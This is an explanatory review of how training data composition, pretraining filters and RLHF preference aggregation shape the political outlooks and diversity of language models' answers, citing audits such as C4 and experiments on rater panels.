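| Example answers | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

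Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The imbalance was much larger in the post-training data, although political text was rarer there. Stereotypes and respectful language were common topics in the example answers, so part of that larger imbalance may come from examples meant to teach politeness towards social groups.

The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. On a test set of news articles labelled by people, it found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. Correcting for this means multiplying each ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents by 0.75/0.59, or 1.27, which raises Dolma 3's ratio from 1.77 to about 2.25. On a smaller test set of documents from the corpus itself, the classifier found 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones, which lowers the multiplier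 to 1.10 and the corrected ratio to 1.9.

Both corrections are rough because they ignore neutral documents that the classifier labelled as political. The classifier mislabelled 14% of the neutral news articles this way. Its error rate must be far lower on ordinary web pages, since it labelled only about 6% of all the documents in Dolma 3 as political. But neutral pages are so numerous that if it wrongly labelled just 1% of them as left-leaning, those errors would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning total.

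As a check on the classifier, Ceron and colleagues matched documents to 94 American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the matches in the three datasets that record web addresses. This is weaker support than it looks, because 74 of the 94 outlets counted as left-leaning, so equal contributions from every outlet would have given 79%. The researchers also included only documents the classifier had already labelled left or right, so the check was not fully independent of it.

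They then compared the data with the models' positions. They asked each model whether it agreed with 239 statements from European voting guides, which help voters find the party closest to their views. Varying the wording and sampling repeatedly produced 2,160 answers per statement. They sorted the statements into eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and the environment. For the documents, they calculated a stance on each issue as (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), where *S* is the number of documents in support and *O* the number opposed.

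Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88 between the stances of models and the stances in the data, across seven pairs of a model and a dataset. Each correlation is based on only eight points, one per issue. For Pythia and the Pile, the correlation was 0.66, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, which does not show a reliable link. Ceron and colleagues stress that the results are associations and do not show that changing the data would change the model.

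The stances in the pretraining corpora were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between corpora, even though different teams had built them and the researchers had chosen them to overlap as little as possible. A model trained on Dolma 3 would therefore probably match the Pile almost as well as its own training data, so it is harder to attribute the match to any one corpus. Adding a second web corpus also probably adds little diversity, because both draw on the same kinds of pages.

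A correlation compares only the pattern across issues, so it can't show whether the models lean further left than their data. A ratio of 1.77 doesn't by itself show that a corpus is skewed, because that depends on the baseline. A page that supports stronger environmental protection counts as left-leaning here, regardless of its evidence. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document what their data contain, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to its source. They don't recommend equal numbers from left and right.

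### Experiments that change the mix

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly changed the mix of opinions in the training data. They took 200 American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans chose different answers, and reworded some of them to make training examples. They built eleven training sets, in which the share of Democratic answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They did the same for two levels of education and two religious groups. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each set, using five sequences of post-training methods.

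On reworded versions of questions covered in training, all five sequences exaggerated the imbalance. A model trained on 70% Democratic answers typically gave the Democratic answer to more than 70% of the questions on which it gave either party's answer. The exaggeration also appeared in the probabilities the models assigned to all the answers, so it was not just an effect of picking the most likely one. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed much closer to the training mix. On questions the training had not covered, the models' answers shifted in the same direction, but less.

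Whether balanced data undid an existing political lean depended on the training method. Liu and colleagues started with eleven versions of one model, whose answers ranged from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round of training on roughly balanced example answers brought every version back to parity. Training on balanced comparisons between answers left most of them close to their starting point, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach parity. Some sequences that included reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers, could not restore parity with any mix of data.

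Smaller models that learned from a partisan model's answers to ordinary tasks also picked up its political lean, even though the training text contained no explicit questions of opinion. Text written by other models is therefore a poor way to add independent sources. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), each generation of small models learned from text written by the previous one, and political content seemed to drift towards neutral and left-wing positions.

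Multiple-choice surveys are much simpler than political conversation, and Liu and colleagues changed only post-training. The best experiment on pretraining text is still Waight and colleagues' study, which added Chinese state news to Llama 2's training data, but it tested heavy exposure to one side. To find out what a balanced political corpus does, researchers would have to pretrain the same model several times on different mixes of political text.

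### Fringe, false and propagandistic text

A developer who collects whatever is available doesn't get a neutral sample. Many websites have a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers (automated collectors) that the owner wants to keep out. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. In the worst case, where all of those sites barred the same crawler, it would be left with 40 of every 100 reputable sites and about 91 of every 100 misinformation sites. Developers can license text from publishers to make up some of the loss.

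Mill's argument supports keeping some false text in the training corpus. A model trained without any text about the claim that vaccines cause autism can't explain to a worried parent where the claim came from or why it is wrong. A model also needs to be trained on propaganda to recognise a slogan. Anyone who removes an opinion as false may be mistaken, which is Mill's main reason for letting people hear it.

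Condorcet's theorem shows the danger of giving text from unreliable outlets equal weight. If eleven independent outlets are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. Adding ten independent outlets that are each right only 40% of the time lowers that to about 52%, barely better than chance.

A corpus can satisfy both arguments, because including a text and deciding how much weight to give it are separate decisions. It can include false claims about an election, preferably alongside the evidence against them, while including accurate reports more often. A piece of propaganda can count as one source, however many websites reprint it. Fringe opinions about values are different, since they can be unpopular without being false. A diverse corpus should cover views such as support for open borders, or for no immigration at all, in enough detail for a model to explain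 them. It doesn't have to give every fringe view as much text as a view that millions of people hold.

### Who sets the weights

Varoquaux (2024), in *When AIs must overcome the data*, argues that no data are unbiased in themselves, because bias is the gap between the data and what someone wants a model to do. Developers reduce that gap by giving some sources more weight than others. This supports the objection that reweighting only moves the choice of outlook from the people who write on the web to the people who weight the sources.

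The objection is partly right. Suppose eight of the ten outlets reprint the ministry's script defending the election. Of the two independent outlets, one also defends the election and the other calls it rigged. The critic's share of the corpus then depends on the rule.

| Rule | Text defending the count | Text calling it rigged |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each outlet | 90% | 10% |
| Equal weight for each independent source | 67% | 33% |
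| Equal weight for each viewpoint | 50% | 50% |

Leaving the web's proportions alone is also a choice, and it favours whoever publishes most. In this example the ministry publishes most, so a developer who refuses to reweight the corpus in effect lets the ministry decide how much each source counts in training.

The rules also differ in how much political judgement they require. A program like the one Waight and colleagues used can detect reprinted passages whichever side they favour, so it would treat an opposition party's press releases the same way as a ministry's. Giving each viewpoint equal weight requires someone to decide what the viewpoints are and which deserve a place, and on a factual question it can produce false balance. If independent observers have good evidence that the count was honest, a corpus split evenly between the two claims is worse than one that favours the truth.

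Merging copies is therefore the easier step to defend and should come first. It can't supply a viewpoint that nobody published, so a developer must still seek out some sources and decide how much of each to include. If the developer publishes those proportions, other people can dispute them, or train a small model with different proportions and compare the answers.

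## What filtering takes out of a corpus

Filtering is the first error correction in a model's training, because it removes supposed faults from the text before pretraining begins. Deleted pages have no weight in training, however carefully the developer weights the rest. Most of the faults, such as website menus, spam, pornography and abuse, have nothing to do with politics, but filters also delete political writing that resembles them.

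### How filters decide

The simplest filter uses a word list. It deletes every page or sentence that contains a listed word, whatever the context. A domain list filter deletes every page on a listed website.

A toxicity classifier is a small program that learns from comments people have labelled as abusive or acceptable. It estimates the probability that a passage is abusive, and the developer deletes passages that score above a chosen cutoff. A lower cutoff removes more abuse but also more harmless text.

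A quality classifier learns to tell a reference collection, such as Wikipedia, from random web pages. In a simple version, each word or phrase has a weight, positive if it is more common in the reference collection and negative if it is less common. The program adds up the weights on a page to get a total *s*, and the page's score is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A page with a total of 0 scores 0.5. If its author adds four phrases with a weight of −0.5 each, the total falls to −2 and the score to 0.12. Because the score depends only on wording, an inaccurate page can score well if its style resembles the reference collection.

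In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on samples from Common Crawl and counted the mentions of named people each one removed. The ranges below cover men and women of Western and post-colonial origin.

| Filter | Mentions removed |
|---|---|
| Word list, mainly sexual terms | 1.6–4.2% |
| Word list, mainly slurs | 0.4–0.9% |
| Toxicity classifiers (three) | 0.1–0.9% |
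| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 11.2–17.2% |
| Quality classifier, pages popular on Reddit as reference | 33.1–44.6% |

Quality classifiers removed far more text than the filters aimed at abuse, but they were poor at removing abuse. The Wikipedia version deleted 15% of sentences but kept about 90% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The toxicity classifiers also disagreed with one another. One flagged 2,649 sentences, and another flagged only 36% of those.

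### One post, filter by filter

Suppose a Thai exile writes a blog post in English about a protest against the king. The post describes the police beating people, quotes the crowd's chants and swears once at the officers. Developers have used each of the following filters, though not necessarily on the same corpus.

A domain filter deletes the post if the blogging service is on its blocklist, perhaps because other customers publish pornography there. Otherwise, a formatting rule may remove lines that have fewer than three words or lack a full stop, which takes out most of the chants. A word filter deletes the whole post if the swear word is on its list, and a toxicity classifier might do the same because of the sentence about the police. A quality classifier compares the angry first-person account with encyclopedia articles and probably gives it a low score.

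A palace press release about the same evening would probably pass every filter, since it consists of complete, polite sentences in the third person. The filters would also remove a post in which a royalist swore at the protesters. They therefore select for formal writing rather than support for the king, although this still helps whichever side has a press office.

### The C4 audit and the language of "quality"

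The best-known early audit was of C4, a corpus made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Its makers deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words, written to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without this filter and examined the deleted pages. In a sample of 100,000, only 31% belonged to groups of largely sexual pages. Others dealt with medicine, law and politics. Because the list includes "sex", the filter would delete a report on police involvement in sex trafficking.

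The list removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text, according to the corpus sizes that Dodge and colleagues give. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained. As expected, long, detailed documents are more likely to be removed, because a single listed word is enough to delete a page. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and such words fall at random, a 400-word news item has a 96% chance of being kept, and a 5,000-word inquiry report has a 61% chance.

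The blocklist also removed 42% of the pages that a classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned. The auditors recommended against using such lists at all.

Later work suggests some caution about the dialect figures. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, to check texts that the same classifier had picked out of C4. Even among the texts the classifier was most confident about, the speakers found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of the 42% was therefore probably spam, which a developer would want to remove.

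Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer automated filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. This result relies on the same classifier, so it has the same weakness. The dialect's share of documents was about 0.03% in FineWeb, a large web corpus, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the subset that a filter selected as educational. Even if most of the labels are wrong, a drop that large suggests selecting for educational value removes nearly all informal writing of this kind.

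In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality classifier for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, from its published description. They used Wikipedia, books and popular web pages as examples of high-quality text, then ran the classifier on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest, and together the factors explained about 14% of the variation between schools.

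The filter scored opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election about 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered a piece's score by about five points. Newspapers in Democratic-leaning counties scored higher on average, but those counties also tend to be more urban and educated, so the correlation doesn't show a preference for the Democrats. The filter could still exclude a rural conservative student's writing because of how people write where she lives.

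Gururangan and colleagues also compared the classifier's scores for thousands of articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets and found no significant difference. The classifier could, however, partly distinguish a wealthy school's newspaper from a poor school's.

### Partisan text in a recent audit

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, which are models that screen requests and answers while a product is in use. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% is not an error rate for a whole corpus.

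The students wanted to keep 54 sentences because removing them would lose a political viewpoint. In one, the writer accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners as voters. That sentence passed all four filters, but all three guardrails flagged it as unsafe. Heated partisan claims can evidently pass the older filters if they contain no obscenities or slurs, but a developer who cleaned a training corpus with a guardrail might lose them. One of the three guardrails, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, has a category for politically sensitive topics, which made up 23% of its unsafe verdicts on sentences that every filter had passed.

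### Why developers filter

Unfiltered web text is mostly unusable. Before the word list was applied, C4's other rules had reduced 1.4 trillion tokens of English to 198 billion by removing material such as fragments and placeholder text. Models can also memorise and repeat their training data, which is a good reason to remove home addresses and medical records. Removing abuse is reasonable too, and Deas and colleagues found that C4's word list did remove many texts that native speakers considered degrading to them.

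The case for filtering is strongest with dangerous instructions, particularly if a developer plans to publish a model's parameters, because nobody can recall the copies. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the preferred safeguard for biological models. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants.

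In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, Wang and Göksel object that companies use the word "alignment" to make content control sound benign. They define censorship as the intentional suppression of content by states and corporations, and accept that it isn't always objectionable. Their definition covers even the deletion of instructions for weapons, so it is too broad to separate good filters from bad ones. They also complain that companies are secretive, which is harder to dispute. Meta has described one of its criteria only as "a variety of Meta safety standards". Stranisci and Hardmeier found no description of filters for harmful text in the technical reports for GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 or DeepSeek-V3.

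### Whether removing text removes what it taught

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could keep a model ignorant of biology relevant to weapons. They used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 papers on the subject, then flagged any document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining corpus. In one version of the filter, they deleted every flagged document. In another, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final portion of the training text and cleared nearly half of them, which reduced deletions there from 9.4% of documents to 5.0%.

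The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, had little knowledge of the subject, but filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated tests. They resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. Models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining resisted for less than a tenth as long. The filtered models could still use the information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

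In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by hiding individual words instead of deleting whole documents. This did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology. An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, in medicine with one seven-thousandth of the computing. It would need about one-thirtieth to match a model trained with whole documents deleted.

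Neither team removed political text, but the same methods should work on text about a massacre or a banned party. The model would then have no suppressed answer for a user to elicit.

Removing abusive text has less predictable effects. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models more polite. The table gives automated toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on one of their two tests.

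| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32 | 29 |
| Example answers | 39 | 38 |
| Preference data | 39 | 27 |
| Weak steering of internal activity | 36 | 16 |

The models that had learned from 4chan started out more toxic than the others but were less toxic after every correction. Li and colleagues think that seeing more abuse gave the models a clearer internal representation of it, which made it easier to suppress. The advantage shrank when 4chan's share rose above 10%. The models were small and the gain from example answers was slight, so the result is a reason to test a toxicity filter before relying on it, but not to stop filtering.

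O'Brien and colleagues suggest how both findings could be true. Precise facts come from relatively few documents, so deleting those documents removes the facts. Rudeness is a general tendency that a model can learn from almost any part of the corpus, and the model may need examples of rudeness to learn what to avoid. If they are right, a toxicity filter that deletes angry accounts of a police shooting could make a model ignorant of the shooting without making it reliably polite.

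Developers can also rewrite abusive passages. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, use a language model to find toxic phrases in a corpus and replace them while preserving the meaning. In the exile's post, this would keep the account of the beating and remove the obscenity. But it would also mean that one model rephrases the political anger of millions of people, and a slogan may no longer express what the crowd meant once the insult is removed.

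### Pages a crawler cannot collect

Some text is missing before any filter runs. In the earlier comparison of robots.txt files, reputable news sites were much more likely than misinformation sites to bar AI crawlers. Paywalls have a similar effect. A crawler usually receives what a non-subscriber would see, which may be a headline and two sentences, and C4's rules delete any page with fewer than five sentences. State news agencies need subscribers less and want a wide audience, so their articles are usually free.

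Suppose independent newspapers publish 100 reports on an election and state outlets publish another 100. If 60 of the independent reports are behind paywalls or closed to crawlers, the state outlets' share of the available reports rises from 50% to 71%, although nobody has deleted anything. Newspapers have good reasons to want payment for their work, but blocking crawlers reduces their influence on what models learn.

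The size of the effect is unknown. The robots.txt figures are broken down by sites' reliability, not by party or ownership, so they can't be used to measure how much state media gain. Nobody seems to have trained otherwise identical models with and without the blocked sites and compared their political answers.

### Filtering for political content in China

Companies in China reportedly filter text for its politics. Ball and Hackemann, relying on a 2024 *Financial Times* report, describe Chinese engineers who begin by removing problematic information and building a collection of forbidden keywords. The technique is the same as C4's word list, but the keywords relate to breaches of the "core socialist values" that Chinese services must uphold.

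A keyword filter removes both support and criticism. If its list includes the name of a banned demonstration, the filter removes the government's condemnation along with the protesters' accounts, and a developer who wants the model to repeat the official version has to add it back. That text could come from approved collections. According to Ball and Hackemann, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" that reflects what party leaders consider safe for training. They add that in 2023 the Chinese authorities blocked Hugging Face, a website where developers worldwide share models and datasets.

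These accounts are second-hand and don't show how thoroughly any company filters its training data. The Chinese model Yi-large wrote a criticism of Xi Jinping before a refusal replaced it, so it had evidently learned enough to criticise him.

### Equal removal for comparable text

A fair filter should remove comparable text from different outlooks at equal rates. To test this, a developer could collect 1,000 posts that insult the police and 1,000 posts of similar length and type that insult protesters, then run both sets through the filter. If it removes 90 of the first set and 62 of the second, the difference is 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 5.1, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

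The posts have to be comparable because overall removal rates can differ for good reasons. If one movement's supporters publish more spam or threats, a filter could remove equal shares from both sides only by being more lenient towards that movement. But the posts shouldn't match word for word, because a word list may contain only one side's slang, and the test can detect this only if each side's posts use its usual language. People from both sides could rate how abusive each post is, and the developer could then compare removal rates for posts with similar ratings.

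Small differences add up over several filters. If each of five filters removes 5% of the remaining posts on one side and 10% on the other, 77% of the first side's posts survive and 59% of the second's. The developer should therefore compare how much of each side's text survives the whole process, including any step that repeats high-scoring pages. This comparison would not detect a filter that deleted every political post, so the developer should also report how much lawful political text the filters remove in total.

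Researchers do not yet routinely compare what filters remove from the political left and right. Stranisci and colleagues leave political belief to future work. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning text in finished corpora, but that finding doesn't establish whether filters caused the imbalance or it already existed on the web. C4 would be a good place to start, because Dodge and colleagues published versions with and without the word-list filter applied, so anyone can compare what it removed from each side.

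## Who gives the feedback and how it is combined

After pretraining, raters who compare a model's answers help determine what it usually writes. Their feedback is a safeguard against censorship only if the raters have different outlooks and the training method preserves their disagreement. Without such a method, even a representative panel can produce a model that nearly always gives the majority's answer.

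Suppose 100 raters compare two responses to the request for a flyer criticising the Thai king. Sixty choose the polite paragraph about the monarchy, and 40 choose the flyer.

### How votes become probabilities

A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. Developers usually fit these scores with the Bradley–Terry method, which Waight and colleagues used to compare models, and write each answer's strength as e^*r*. Under this method, a rater chooses answer A over answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*A − *r*B))), so equal scores mean an even chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters split 60–40 between two answers, the gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, which accurately records the disagreement.

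Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent projects keep only the majority's verdict on each pair of responses and treat dissenting judgments as noise. A 60–40 split is then recorded the same way as a 99–1 split.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores without changing too much from its starting version. This step and the reward model are together called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability/starting probability) over the model's answers. A higher β penalises change more heavily.

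*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from the known solution to this problem, in which a fully trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(*r*/β). Training therefore multiplies the starting odds in favour of the paragraph by exp(0.405/β), which is 1.5 when β is 1 and about 58 when β is 0.1.

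| Paragraph's starting probability | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 99.6% |

If the starting model writes the paragraph and the flyer equally often, training with β = 1 reproduces the raters' split, while β = 0.1 almost eliminates the flyer, although 40% of the panel chose it. The starting model also affects the result. If it wrote the paragraph only 20% of the time, the model trained with β = 1 still writes the flyer in most cases, even though most raters preferred the paragraph.

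Starting models rarely give two answers equal probability. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama 2 7b, their starting model, it usually gave nearly all the probability to one of the two. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because every extra word lowers an answer's probability. They call the extreme case, in which the minority's preference has virtually no effect, "preference collapse". If training doesn't penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, even a 51–49 split leads it to give the majority's answer every time.

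Developers often set β well below 1. *ARMOR* (2026) uses a value of 1 only as a stress test, and *PrAg-PO* (2026) treats 0.04 as unusually large. Only the ratio of the score to β matters, and the rewards in those papers are on different scales, so their β values can't be used directly in the table. Developers may also stop training before the model reaches the theoretical solution. According to Xiao and colleagues, this reduces the bias but can't remove it. Liu, Xu and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in models trained on partisan survey answers.

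Because the formula causes much of the exaggeration, changing it can help. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, which makes an answer's probability proportional to e^*r* whatever the starting model, and so preserves the 60–40 split. But the starting model also keeps the output in ordinary language, so they had to limit the change to answers that were already reasonably likely under that model. On their measure of mismatch with the raters' preferences, where 0 is perfect, Llama 2 7b improved from 2.23 to 1.57. In one comparison, the new method also made answers almost twice as long. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) takes a similar approach, with separate settings for the variety of the answers and their closeness to the starting model.

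### Pooled ratings as an election

Pooling ratings of more than two possible answers amounts to holding an election, and the voting rule affects which answer wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studied cases where raters' choices depend on something the reward model never sees, such as their politics or income. It proved that, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the probability that a rater prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative.

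Suppose 100 raters compare a sharp flyer, a mild flyer and a refusal. Fifty-five rank the sharp flyer first, the mild flyer second and the refusal last. The other 45 rank the mild flyer first, the refusal second and the sharp flyer last.

| Answer | Beats sharp flyer | Beats mild flyer | Beats refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp flyer | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Mild flyer | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
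| Refusal | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The mild flyer gets the highest score, although a majority prefers the sharp one to either alternative. Borda counts favour answers that few people strongly dislike. That is a reasonable way to choose one answer for everybody, but Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. A protester who wanted a sharp flyer would get a milder one, and might never learn that the model could have written a sharper one.

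Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can also manipulate the result. If the 55 supporters of the sharp flyer organised and falsely claimed to prefer a refusal to the mild flyer, the mild flyer's average would drop to 45% and the sharp flyer would win. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes one defence, which is to fit several sets of scores and take their median.

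The vote also depends on which candidate answers are included. If the raters judge ten nearly identical sharp flyers instead of one, each of the ten averages about 51% and the mild flyer only 50%, even though no rater has changed their mind. A language model normally writes the candidates, so the kinds of answers it tends to produce can change the result. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. This is the same idea as counting reprinted news articles as one source, and it also requires someone to decide how similar two texts must be.

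Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. In a hypothetical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less. If 80% of users lose one point of usefulness from reading about the grants and 20% gain 20 points, mentioning them benefits the average user by 3.2 points, but most users would still prefer answers that leave them out. This would be training-induced censorship, although nobody meant to hide the grants.

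No method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how large the resulting loss can be. Suppose raters are consistent enough to pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and each makes one comparison. For some populations of such raters, no method achieves more than about 40% of the best possible average satisfaction. When raters are very consistent, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad as this unavoidable loss, and it can be far worse if the model has to stay close to its starting point. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much satisfaction ordinary users lose.

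Nash learning, which does best on average satisfaction in this analysis, trains a model to write answers that raters would prefer, on average, to those of any rival model. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends it because it respects majority rule, which RLHF can violate. Nash learning also mixes several answers when majority preferences form a cycle. But if one answer beats every other, however narrowly, Nash learning without a penalty for movement always gives that answer. The minority of 40 raters who preferred the flyer to the polite paragraph would then have no influence.

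### Answers narrower than the training text

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, tested whether real models give a narrower range of answers than people do. They define generative monoculture as output that varies less, in some chosen respect, than the human writing on the same task in the training data. For one of their two tasks, book reviewing, they collected ten Goodreads reader reviews for each of 742 books, assuming the models had trained on those reviews, and asked each model for up to ten reviews of each book. A classifier labelled every review positive or negative, and they averaged the labels for each book.

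| Reviewer | Books with average positivity above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Human readers | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, after pretraining only | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, Llama 2 plus example answers | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, which also had RLHF | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The models' reviews of each book also covered fewer topics than human readers' reviews did. Llama 2 Chat wrote much less than human readers about a group of topics with keywords such as "rob" and "kill". Wu and colleagues think preference training probably caused this. A similar reluctance in political answers could make a model avoid describing a massacre.

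The other task was to solve 100 easy programming problems. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote correct solutions that resembled one another much more than human solutions did. The models' code was also more than twice as likely to be correct, so a narrower range of answers can be an improvement when a question has right answers.

The obvious remedies did not work well. Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as particular people only reduced the share of books whose reviews were almost all positive from 82.1% to 58.1%. Raising the temperature to 1.5, with no limit on unlikely words, caused almost half its reviews to fail a fluency test.

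Wu and colleagues suggest that preference training is the main cause of the loss of variety, and the comparison between Llama 2 models supports this. However, different teams trained Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat on different data, so the models differ in more than their training method. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a later study that also traced the loss to preference training and found that training on example answers preserved variety. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers can make output more or less varied than the human text, depending on the model and the dataset.

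The same paper describes a cause that comes from the raters, who tend to choose wording that is more probable under a base model, even when both answers are equally correct. Conventional answers therefore earn higher scores even before β amplifies the difference, and recruiting more raters with the same habit does not help. A familiar official phrase might score higher for the same reason.

### Whether the raters' politics matter

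In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested different choices of raters and different ways of handling their disagreements. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to gender-related prompts. People who rated the same answer disagreed in about 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the ratings.

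Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Both effects were small but consistent across the seven models. The method of handling disagreement among raters had larger effects.

| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity score |
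|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating gives a model more examples to learn from, which could explain part of the advantage. But averaging worked almost as well with only one rating per answer, so the quantity of data can't be the whole explanation. Reducing the five-point scale to yes or no also weakened the effect, from 0.242 to 0.198. Taking a majority vote from a diverse panel would have weakened the effect by more than twice the difference between male and female raters.

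This experiment provides only limited evidence about censorship. Its prompts were not about parties or governments. The models' answers were scored by GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. A less toxic model also may not represent minority opinions any better.

*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) studied comments on American news about LGBTQ+ people and trained separate classifiers on labels from Republicans, Democrats and independents. The classifiers reproduced some of their raters' political disagreements, although they agreed with one another more than the raters did. Raters' disagreements depended more on their political leanings than on their sexual orientation, so a panel balanced only by demographic group could miss the more important political divide.

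Demographic balance sometimes makes little difference. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found no relevant link between raters' backgrounds and their judgements. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between actions in everyday situations, and their tendencies were similar across nationalities, ages and genders. Even in Ali and colleagues' study, liberals and conservatives each disagreed a good deal among themselves. For political answers, it seems better to ask raters their views on the disputed issue than to infer them from age or race.

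The raters who shape commercial models are often unrepresentative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling the labels of unrepresentative contractors does not produce society's preferences. Olmo 3's example answers and preference data also leaned left.

### Choices that raters never see

Even a representative panel can only choose among the answers it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, religious raters can't express their preference, and the reward model can't learn it.

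To find out how common this problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests that reflected different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within each country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models. Almost all of the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The researchers estimated that these answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

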